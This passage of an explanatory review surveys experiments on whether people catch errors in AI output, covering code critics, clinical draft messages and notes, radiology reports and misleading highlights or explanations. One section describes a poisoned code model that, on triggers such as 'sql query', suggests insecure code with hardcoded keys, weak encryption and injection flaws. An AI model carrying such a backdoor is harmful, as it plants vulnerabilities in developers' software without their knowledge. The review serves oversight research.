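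Another possible explanation is that comparing critiques of unaltered programs teaches a critic little about finding severe bugs, even when raters agree closely, because many of those programs contain none. McAleese and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for inserting bugs, and their test doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the test shows that giving raters programs with known errors can make a large difference to the model trained on their comparisons. The researchers' naive extrapolation is that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as a CriticGPT model did.

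### Developers with a poisoned assistant

The contractors at OpenAI knew their job was to find problems. Someone who asks an assistant for code usually wants to finish some work, and may see no reason to look for problems. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation with 30 professional developers from three companies. The developers had an average of ten years' programming experience, and 12 worked mainly in security.

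In a poisoning attack, someone slips harmful examples into the data that a model learns from. Oh and colleagues trained an open code model, CodeGen, on insecure programs so that it suggested insecure code whenever a request contained a trigger such as "sql query", and normal code otherwise. They did not tell the developers in the study about the poisoning or that the study was about security.

Each developer completed three small tasks for an imaginary application. The first was to encrypt social security numbers, and the assistant suggested two insecure choices. One was a fixed key written into the program, which would let anyone who saw the code decrypt the numbers. The other was ECB, a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of encrypted text. The second task was to look up students in a database by their major. The assistant suggested pasting the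 user's input straight into the database query, which would let an attacker type in commands. The third task was to find the IP address for a domain name, and the suggested code would let an attacker attach a command to the name and have the computer run it.

All these programs do what the task asks. Running them on normal input doesn't reveal the danger, so a developer has to recognise it from the code itself.

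Ten developers had a tool that wrote code from a request in English (code generation), ten had one that suggested the next piece of code as they typed (code completion), and ten had no AI tool. All thirty could search the internet. The first figure in each table cell is the share of developers whose final program had the flaw, and the figure in brackets is the share who introduced it by accepting the tool's suggestion.

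| Flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Open to database commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Open to system commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Across the four flaws, developers using the code generation tool accepted the planted version in 33 of 40 cases, or about 83%. That rate is higher than in the study by Saunders and colleagues, where unaided labellers missed the flaw in 73% of misleading summaries, and far higher than in school mathematics, where students missed a third of the faulty steps. But the labellers and students knew they were supposed to look for errors. The groups of developers were also small. If nine people in a group of ten accept a flaw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

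The code completion figures are not miss rates, because many of these developers never saw the insecure suggestion. They tended to search the web first, and if they pasted in a complete piece of code, the tool had nothing to complete. One developer had already picked a secure encryption mode when his program produced an unrelated error. While he was fixing it, the tool suggested the insecure ECB mode and he accepted it.

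Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote a database query that was open to attack, so the assistant can hardly have made the results worse on that task. The developers who used the assistant probably missed the planted error because the suggestion looked like code they would have written themselves.

On the other two tasks, the developers without a tool did much better, mostly because they started from better code rather than because they were more careful. For encryption, several of them copied a web example that happened to be secure or followed the official documentation. For the domain lookup, eight developers kept the command's safe default setting without thinking about it. The only person in the group who wrote a secure database query did so by accident while removing errors.

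Developers may also notice a flaw and accept it anyway. In interviews afterwards, most of the security specialists knew the general dangers, and some had sensed that the study was about security. They said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the limited time. None of the eight specialists who had an AI tool ended up with a secure encryption key, and overall they did no better than the other developers. With only four specialists in each group, this is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, but it shows that people who know about a kind of flaw can still let it into their code.

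Distrust of AI code may not help much either. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, most of them students. About half said they trusted code completion tools often or always, but only 12% said so of code generation tools. In the laboratory, developers still accepted most of the insecure suggestions from the code generation tool. The survey and the experiment involved different people, so the developers in the experiment may have been more trusting than the survey respondents.

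### Reviewing code with an AI label or an AI review

Developers might be less careful with code just because a model wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had added faults such as a wrong variable or function call. They labeled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and varied which participants saw the labels, so that the same passage appeared both with and without one.

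Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex passages. As a sign of how thoroughly people read, the researchers measured how far their eyes jumped between points, and this distance stayed about the same. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

The label made these reviewers slow down, at least in a session where reviewing was all they had to do. The developers studied by Oh and colleagues knew that their code came from a tool and still skimmed it. Whether someone is reviewing code or trying to get a program working may matter more than whether they know the code's origin. Earlier research has linked time spent looking at faulty code to finding more bugs, but it is unknown whether the additional time had that effect here. Khojah and colleagues told participants that they would not be assessed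 and deliberately did not count the faults they found.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, counted how many planted issues reviewers caught and also tested AI help. They recruited 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who completed 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The programs were not written by a model. The researchers had inserted 48 issues, between one and seven per program, and avoided anything too obvious, such as a bug that crashes the program. Most of the issues made a program harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Going by the percentages in the paper, only about 14 of the 48 were defects in what the program did, so this test was broader than OpenAI's.

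Developers worked either alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was automatically generated.

Developers found more low-severity issues with ChatGPT's review than alone, but not more high-severity ones. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and commented mostly on the places it had pointed to, whereas people working alone commented on a much wider range of places. ChatGPT's review didn't save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

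This may not contradict the benefit that McAleese and colleagues reported, because they had trained their critic specifically to find serious bugs, while Tufano and colleagues asked the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT for a detailed review. The OpenAI contractors also commonly deleted the critic's comments, although the two papers' descriptions don't allow an exact comparison. With about 24 reviews in each condition, Tufano and colleagues could also have missed a moderate improvement on serious issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find bugs in code review, still cites a controlled study with the findings Tufano and colleagues reported as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

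### Students who know that the code is broken

Pădurean and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, analysing 2,636 sessions by 917 students on an introductory C course. The students did the work at home for credit, over a week. In one case, a student asked for part of a list to be sorted in ascending order. The model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a correct program with one loop inside another, but the student received a faulty version in which the inner loop started from the wrong position.

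The study is large but does not provide miss rates. It does show what people do once they know that something is wrong. Students edited the code directly more often when the bug had been inserted than when the failure came from the model's response to their own prompt, and their next attempt succeeded more often. An inserted bug usually sits in one place in an otherwise working program, while a program written from an unclear prompt may be wrong throughout. When their own prompt had led to the failure, students more often rewrote it, for instance to add a missing constraint or an unusual case that the program should handle.

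## Simulated clinical work with errors in draft messages and notes

A clinician who reviews a model's draft usually also sends the message or signs the note, so any error she leaves in reaches a patient or a record that other clinicians use. Researchers simulate this by asking clinicians to edit drafts with known errors and checking whether each error is still in the final text. An error that a clinician saw but thought harmless also counts as a miss, because the patient receives the same message either way.

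### Faulty replies to patients

Nearly 90% of US health systems have an online portal where patients can write to their doctors, and some large systems now use a model to draft the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. Most measured the accuracy, empathy or length of the drafts, or how often clinicians used them.

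Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third did not treat a patient's reported signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

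For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to address it sufficiently, according to a brief by Epocrates. Only five physicians flagged the child's ketoacidosis, so one of the most dangerous errors was also one of the most often missed. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. One physician corrected all four drafts.

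Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so four to eight must have edited the draft without addressing the error. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful checking would count these physicians as careful.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. Fifteen of the 20 considered the drafts safe to use, though at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a message containing an error. Seventy percent called the drafts accurate, which is a fairly reasonable description, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

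Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, because people tend to check an automated system less when it is usually right. They also mention heavy workloads and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once the draft offers a plausible one. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment can't separate their effects, because every physician worked with the same mix of sound and faulty drafts and none answered the messages without a draft.

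Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many of the misses the drafts caused. A physician who writes a reply from memory can also give outdated vaccination advice. Similarly, most developers who worked without an AI tool in the experiment by Oh and colleagues wrote an insecure database query. The ketoacidosis case may be different, though this is a guess, because a doctor who reads the message with no suggested answer has to think of a diagnosis herself.

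### Twenty physicians and four errors

With only 20 physicians, chance could have affected the miss rates substantially. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 43% to 82%. For 15 of 20, it is about 53% to 89%, so most physicians of this kind probably miss the ketoacidosis error in this setting.

These intervals cover only the chance involved in who took part. They say nothing about how the result would change with different errors, and recruiting more physicians wouldn't help with that. Suppose that miss rates for serious errors in draft replies vary from error to error with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average of four errors picked at random would then have a standard error of

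25 / √4 = 12.5 points

even if a million physicians reviewed each one. And researchers who need serious errors for an experiment don't pick them at random. A wrong dose or a reply meant for another patient might be much easier or harder to notice than the four in this set, so "physicians miss two thirds of errors in AI drafts" is too broad a conclusion.

The published counts also cover only the faulty drafts. The physician who corrected all four may have been unusually perceptive, or may have rewritten most of the replies anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing what each physician changed in the 14 sound drafts.

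The miss rate could be higher or lower in real inboxes than in the simulation. Clinicians in practice ignore most of the drafts they get, and used only 12% and 20% of them in two of the larger deployments that Hu and colleagues reviewed. If they mostly discard the bad ones, fewer errors reach patients than the simulation would suggest. Clinicians also often know the patient and can open the record, which may help them catch errors. But they answer messages between appointments, and may have less time and quiet than they would in a simulation.

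### Draft radiology reports

One pilot experiment, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), did include work without a model's draft. Three radiologists wrote reports on scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 produce the drafts and deliberately put one to three errors into half of them. Starting from a draft cut the average time per report by 24%, from 573 seconds to 435. The number of clinically significant errors in the finished reports did not differ significantly between the two methods.

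This is more encouraging than the result for patient messages, but it doesn't measure how often radiologists missed the planted errors. The errors in the finished reports could include both planted ones that a radiologist left in and the radiologist's own. Drafts might prevent some mistakes and introduce others, leaving the total unchanged. With three readers, a moderate increase in errors could also go undetected.

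Radiologists may still be in a better position to catch errors than physicians answering messages. A radiologist has to read the scan anyway, so she can compare each sentence of the draft with the image. A physician who reads in a draft reply that a child probably has a stomach virus has to think of the alternative diagnosis from her own knowledge.

Radiologists seem to do quite well when finding errors is their only task. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating radiology reports, four board-certified radiologists looked for errors that researchers had inserted into reports, without knowing that each report had between zero and seven. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when a report had one or two inserted errors, 2.7 when it had three or four, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. They rarely raised false alarms, logging three errors in total across 32 readings of reports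 with no inserted errors. The averages don't show whether each logged error was an inserted one, but they suggest that the radiologists missed a minority of the inserted errors, and perhaps a larger share in the reports that had the most.

The researchers intended every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the hallucinations, such as added findings, as insignificant. Radiologists editing a draft might therefore notice some of these errors and choose to leave them in.

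### Wrong statements in notes written by people

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) has a much larger set of planted medical errors, but no language model wrote the texts. Each of its 3,848 clinical texts is either correct or contains one inserted error. The error is a wrong diagnosis, a wrong next step in managing the patient, a wrong drug, another wrong treatment, or the wrong organism named as the cause of an infection.

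For 3,360 of the texts, annotators with medical backgrounds took patient stories from exam questions and added either the right answer or a wrong one. In one, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the text gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The examination findings, including the absence of any murmur, point instead to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students put errors in half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A reader with enough medical knowledge can therefore find the errors without consulting another document.

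Two doctors reviewed a total of 569 notes from the test set. They judged whether each note contained an error and, if so, identified the sentence and corrected it. The first doctor was right about whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time and identified the right sentence 65.9% of the time. The second scored 71.6% and 66.8%.

These scores also include error-free notes that the doctors correctly passed. About 51% of the notes in the test set contained errors. If the doctors' notes had the same mix, the first doctor could have missed between 0% and 40% of the errors, and the second up to 55%. Ben Abacha and colleagues also report the share of each type of error that the doctors caught, and the miss rates below are based on those figures.

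| Type of error | Doctor 1, did not flag the note | Doctor 1, did not find the sentence | Doctor 2, did not flag the note | Doctor 2, did not find the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 17% | 31% | 28% | 32% |
| Management | 17% | 40% | 31% | 37% |
| Treatment | 28% | 32% | 27% | 30% |
| Drug | 20% | 28% | 18% | 24% |
| Causal organism | 27% | 27% | 57% | 71% |

When each error type is weighted by how common it is in the test set, the first doctor failed to flag about 19% of the errors and the second about 29%. Each doctor failed to find the right sentence about 34% of the time. The high figures for causal organisms come from very few notes, since the whole test set has only 18 errors of this type.

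There is a problem with these numbers, however. A sound note that a doctor passes counts as correct for both the verdict and the sentence. The two accuracy scores can therefore differ only because of flawed notes in which the doctor sensed an error but chose the wrong sentence. This means that

gap in accuracy = share of notes with an error × gap in catch rate

For the first doctor, the gap in accuracy is 13.7 points and the gap in catch rate is about 14.8, which implies that over 90% of the notes had an error. The second doctor's scores imply a similar share. For two of the models in the paper, the same calculation gives the expected 51%. Either nearly all the doctors' notes had errors, or the figures by type include some error-free notes and aren't true catch rates. The doctors' miss rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

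On the hospital notes, the first doctor gave the right verdict 76% of the time but picked the right sentence only 42% of the time, the largest gap between noticing an error and locating it. The inserted errors contradicted other parts of the note, so the doctor may often have noticed a contradiction but picked the wrong statement as the error. In practice, this could lead a clinician to "correct" a true statement. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a later comparison of models with physicians, reports that models often picked a sentence next to the error and that physicians rarely did. That is hard to reconcile with the first doctor's 42%, unless the wrong sentences this doctor picked were further from the error.

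Some of the exam-based errors are also debatable. In one text, a tired, pale woman with heartburn and a fast pulse gets a test for hidden blood in her stool, but the reference answer is to refer her for an endoscopy. The first doctor objected instead to the lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy, and the second marked the text as correct. An exam question has one best answer, but a doctor reading a colleague's note may reasonably accept the second best, which the table counts as a miss.

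Among the models the paper tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, giving the right verdict 70.2% of the time, slightly below both doctors. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged about 95% of the flawed texts, far more than either doctor, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the sound ones. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later combined several copies of one model, some of which settled disagreements between the others. This system scored 77.0% on the verdict and 71.6% on finding the erroneous sentence. The second score is higher than either doctor's, although the doctors reviewed only part of the test set. The underlying model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the doctors' lead in the original paper doesn't show who would do better today.

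### Proofreading and experience

Radiology researchers have run similar tests with reports that people wrote. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, inserted errors into Chinese emergency reports and had 12 radiologists proofread them. Half of the 100 test reports had no errors, and the other half had 64 in total. Some errors could be found by comparing two lines, such as a bone fragment described in the left little finger but placed in the right one in the conclusion. Others were misspellings or wrong units.

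Residents, who were still in training, missed 47% to 48% of the errors, while senior and attending radiologists missed between 6% and 31%. The model DeepSeek-R1 missed 16% when the researchers first gave it six example reports, and 39% without them.

Miss rates were quite different in other tests of this kind. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists missed 10.7% of the errors in 200 reports, and attending radiologists and residents missed 20%. Shen, Wu and colleagues cite a test with head CT reports in which human readers missed between 31% and 67% of factual errors.

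Specialists proofreading their own kind of report can miss from 6% to 67% of inserted errors, so a single miss rate for clinicians would be of little use. The physicians in the patient message experiment missed a larger share of the errors than most of these readers, but they worked under quite different conditions. They had replies to send, and only four of their 18 drafts contained errors. Two of the errors required them to recognise an emergency, whereas a proofreader can catch a switch from left to right without making a diagnosis.

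### Information that a draft leaves out

Shen, Wu and colleagues also tested omissions. To illustrate, they describe a report whose body mentions thickened sinus linings and fluid but whose conclusion reads "normal study". Residents caught only 25% to 50% of the critical omissions, although a reader could find them by comparing one part of the report with another.

If a visit note leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, the reader can catch the omission only by remembering the conversation, listening to a recording or checking the record. Such omissions matter a great deal for AI scribes, which listen to medical visits and draft the notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

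Omissions are also hard to create. Fox and colleagues built a set of visit notes, each with one known fact removed, and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 44% failed a later check, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. Deleting a single sentence may therefore leave the fact in the note, in which case the experiment doesn't test whether reviewers notice an omission.

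Fox and colleagues tested models as reviewers, giving them a transcript of the visit to check against. Across eight task setups, the models rated the flawed note below its error-free counterpart 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%). The physicians in the patient message experiment, however, caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty catching omissions is specific to models rather than common to all reviewers.

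Four drafts are limited evidence for that conclusion. The two replies that left out a warning also differ from an incomplete visit note. The physicians could read the patient's own description of the symptoms in the message they were answering and needed to recognize what it meant, whereas someone checking a note for omissions has to go through a long conversation and check whether each important fact was included.

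In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 AI summaries of medical conversations or hospital stays alongside the source. The study used natural errors rather than deliberately placed ones. The clinicians highlighted important sentences in the source that were missing from the summary, then edited the summary. For about half the documents, a tool also flagged likely omissions and unsupported statements.

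Without flags, the three clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. Two of them found 70% and 63%, and the third found only 20%. With flags, they highlighted 60.3%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). The abstract reports an increase from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the second figure counts any omission the tool flagged as covered, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences the tool had flagged.

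The edited summaries are a better guide to what would have reached the record. In a GPT-5 check of 70 of them, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 points, with or without flags. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences with flags and 47% without. The flags may not have caused this difference, because the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates. Reviews took a little over 11 minutes in both conditions.

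Part of the 50% miss rate probably reflects disagreement about what a summary should include. GPT-5 decided which omissions were real, using a human-written summary as a guide, and only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on its list. The clinicians averaged more than 30 highlights per document, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Deliberately removing a specific fact avoids some of this disagreement, but people can still differ over whether the fact belonged in the summary.

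The checking tools Fox and colleagues tested miss most omissions, though better tools may help. In their most sensitive method, a model lists the facts in the transcript, then checks the note for each one. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. A clinician could work through the same kind of list by hand, but this would take up some of the time the scribe is supposed to save.

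### The missing experiment on AI visit notes

No controlled experiment appears to have placed known errors in AI-written visit notes and counted how many the signing clinician caught. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training young doctors to use AI scribes, similarly notes that the published evidence mostly concerns time saved and the burden on clinicians. The gap is serious because hospitals rely on the clinician's review to catch a scribe's errors.

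*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a related test of scribes, using simulated visits in English and Spanish in which the researchers introduced interpreting errors. The scribes carried the errors into the notes, but no clinician had to catch them before signing. Audits of scribes in use, such as one in which physicians evaluated 356 AI-generated notes, can count only the errors that the auditors notice.

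The patient message experiment is a poor substitute for a study of visit notes, because the clinician who signs a visit note was there. She may remember that the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and notice that the note omits it. But if she signs her notes in the evening after twenty visits, she may no longer remember which patient said what, and a fluent note might even replace her own memory. A useful experiment would have clinicians conduct simulated visits and sign the notes either immediately or hours later. Some notes would contain a false statement, some would omit a fact, and some would have no errors. The experiment would also need a comparison group of clinicians who write their own notes, since they forget things too.

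## When AI assistance misleads reviewers or does not help

A reviewer who uses a critic model has to judge the critic's comments as well as the answer. When CriticGPT found the bug in ChatGPT's "/safedir" program, it also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities". McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious these other issues were. A reviewer who couldn't tell which comment mattered might have marked the program down for the wrong reason.

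### Longer critiques and invented bugs

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a particular bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. As a made-up example, suppose a critic has four possible comments on a program, with 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chances of being right. If it makes only the first comment, it reports an average of 0.9 real problems and 0.1 false ones, compared with 1.9 real and 2.1 false if it makes all four.

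People were the most cautious in this trade-off. In the part of OpenAI's training data that includes critiques by people, their critiques averaged 126 tokens and the models' averaged 310. McAleese and colleagues give the rates of nitpicks and invented bugs only in charts, which clearly show the lowest rates for unaided people, followed by people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT.

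The researchers also built a search method that lets developers choose how much a critic reports. Each comment in a CriticGPT critique begins by quoting a passage of the code. The method forces the model to start a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation in each of those and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. This produces 28 candidate critiques, and the method picks the one with the highest value of

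reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers tried four settings, in which the average critique quoted between two and five passages, and most of their results for CriticGPT use the setting with about four. Without the search, the trained critic was so cautious that its critiques of naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's output could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's own.

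Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any of these settings. Their critiques had fewer false claims when similarly comprehensive, because people removed some of the critic's mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would give the best training data, because it was too expensive to collect separate human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models. It is also hard to know in advance whether missed bugs or invented ones do more harm. If a critic misses a bug, a faulty answer may keep a high rating, and if it invents one, a sound answer may be marked down. The researchers add that critics might introduce new biases. Random mistakes by raters partly cancel out over many ratings, but a critic that always objects to the same harmless habit would push ratings in one direction.

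For a reviewer that developers use at work, OpenAI did choose a balance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer built for the Codex coding agent, and explain that they accepted somewhat fewer catches in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

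P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Solving for the probability that the comment is correct gives a threshold:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours is then worth making if it has more than about a 12% chance of being right, while a comment about a spelling mistake that would waste 6 minutes needs a 94% chance.

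Trębacz and colleagues use the opposite priorities for the automatic checks that help train their code-writing models. There they try to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms, since no developer has to read each one. A critic that assists human raters is somewhere between these cases because someone has to read every comment, but the raters are paid to do so and can't switch the tool off.

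### Programming problems where critiques gave no clear help

OpenAI tested directly whether critiques help raters choose between two programs written for a competition problem. ChatGPT rarely solved the hard problems, so McAleese and colleagues sampled many attempts until they had one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a model's critique of each program and had up to 20 minutes to pick the working one without running either. The critiques produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply on harder problems, so they had plenty of room to improve.

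The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power, because it had one try at each program while ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem. They did not test this by giving the critic many more tries.

More tries would help with some bugs. A critic with a 10% chance of finding a bug on each independent try has a 65% chance of finding it at least once in ten tries. But if the critic doesn't understand why the program fails, its chance may be close to zero however often it tries. Ten tries also give the critic ten chances to invent a bug in the program that works. Extra computing power therefore helps only if the critic, or something else, can separate the true claims from the false ones.

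Invented bugs do particular damage in a choice between two programs. Suppose that the critic describes the real bug in the failing program with probability h, and an equally convincing false bug in the working program with probability f. A contractor with no opinion of her own picks the program that has no serious complaint against it, and guesses if both or neither have one. Her accuracy is

½ + (h − f)/2

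If the critic finds half of the real bugs but makes a convincing false complaint about 40% of the working programs, it raises a reviewer's accuracy only from 50% to 55%, a gain that a small experiment could easily miss. The paper does not give these two rates for the competition problems, so false complaints are only a possible explanation. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search method.

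An experiment by Trębacz and colleagues bears on the computing explanation. They varied how much their code reviewer could reason and counted how many known serious issues it found. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the issues, and more reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. A critic evidently doesn't always need as much computing power as the model that wrote the code.

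However, an earlier AI reviewer had already found all of those issues, and people had confirmed them. The competition programs, by contrast, were difficult because the researchers looked for pairs that people struggled to tell apart. With less reasoning, the newer reviewer's performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. More computing power might well have helped with the competition problems, but nobody has shown that it would.

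Saunders and colleagues' weak result with model-written critiques also came from people comparing two answers, the kind of judgement RLHF uses most.

### Highlights and explanations

A tool can also mislead people without making any claim about errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, March 2025) introduced "highlighted chain of thought" (HoT). A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning, and HoT prompts the model to mark the key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that use them. The reader sees each fact and its later use in the same colour.

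The researchers asked 63 students whether models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student had up to two minutes to judge each of ten answers. Some students saw answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and all of the mistakes were natural errors.

Students took an average of 47 seconds per answer with highlights, compared with 62 seconds without them. With highlights, they accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without. But they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without.

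Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, fell from 1.39 without highlights to 1.14 with them, so students became somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c) rose from 0.11 to 0.45, so they also became much more willing to accept what they read.

The harm is better established than the benefit. Students varied a lot, and if the two groups were about the same size, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers was about 2.6 standard errors, while the gain on correct answers was less than one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually correct, and estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy over a realistic mixture of answers. Based on their averages, this is true if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Even then, overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a correct answer and approving a wrong one.

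These results seem to conflict with the large benefit that Kambhamettu and colleagues found from linking summaries of doctors' notes to their sources. The difference may be whether checking the source reveals the error. If a summary mentions a test that the doctor never ordered, the linked passage shows the discrepancy. But in an arithmetic answer, every number from the question can be correctly highlighted even when the calculation is wrong.

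Written explanations had a similar effect in an earlier experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and others read an explanation by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), which gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

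Explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, and Wikipedia paragraphs raised it to 73%. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the paragraphs took two and a half. The table splits the claims in both experiments by whether the model was right, even for participants who did not see ChatGPT's explanations.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
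|---|---|---|
| Plain answer (Nguyen and colleagues) | 79% | 72% |
| Highlighted answer (Nguyen and colleagues) | 84% | 55% |
| Claim only (Si and colleagues) | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (Si and colleagues) | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation (Si and colleagues) | 87% | 35% |

When the explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than random guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. The researchers also tried showing ChatGPT's best arguments for both sides, or an explanation together with the Wikipedia paragraphs. Both methods made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither improved overall accuracy compared with showing the paragraphs alone.

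Citations can persuade specialists too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and physicians had first answered correctly, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

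The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so this difference isn't purely an effect of the citations. A source may look supportive because the question is hard, and a physician who already finds the model's answer persuasive may read its sources more generously. But people can't rely on a citation to alert them to a wrong answer if it seems to support that answer.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

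Natural errors tend to occur on difficult questions, where people might have gone wrong anyway. Randomised trials can avoid this problem by deliberately giving some participants wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

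The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If these figures cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

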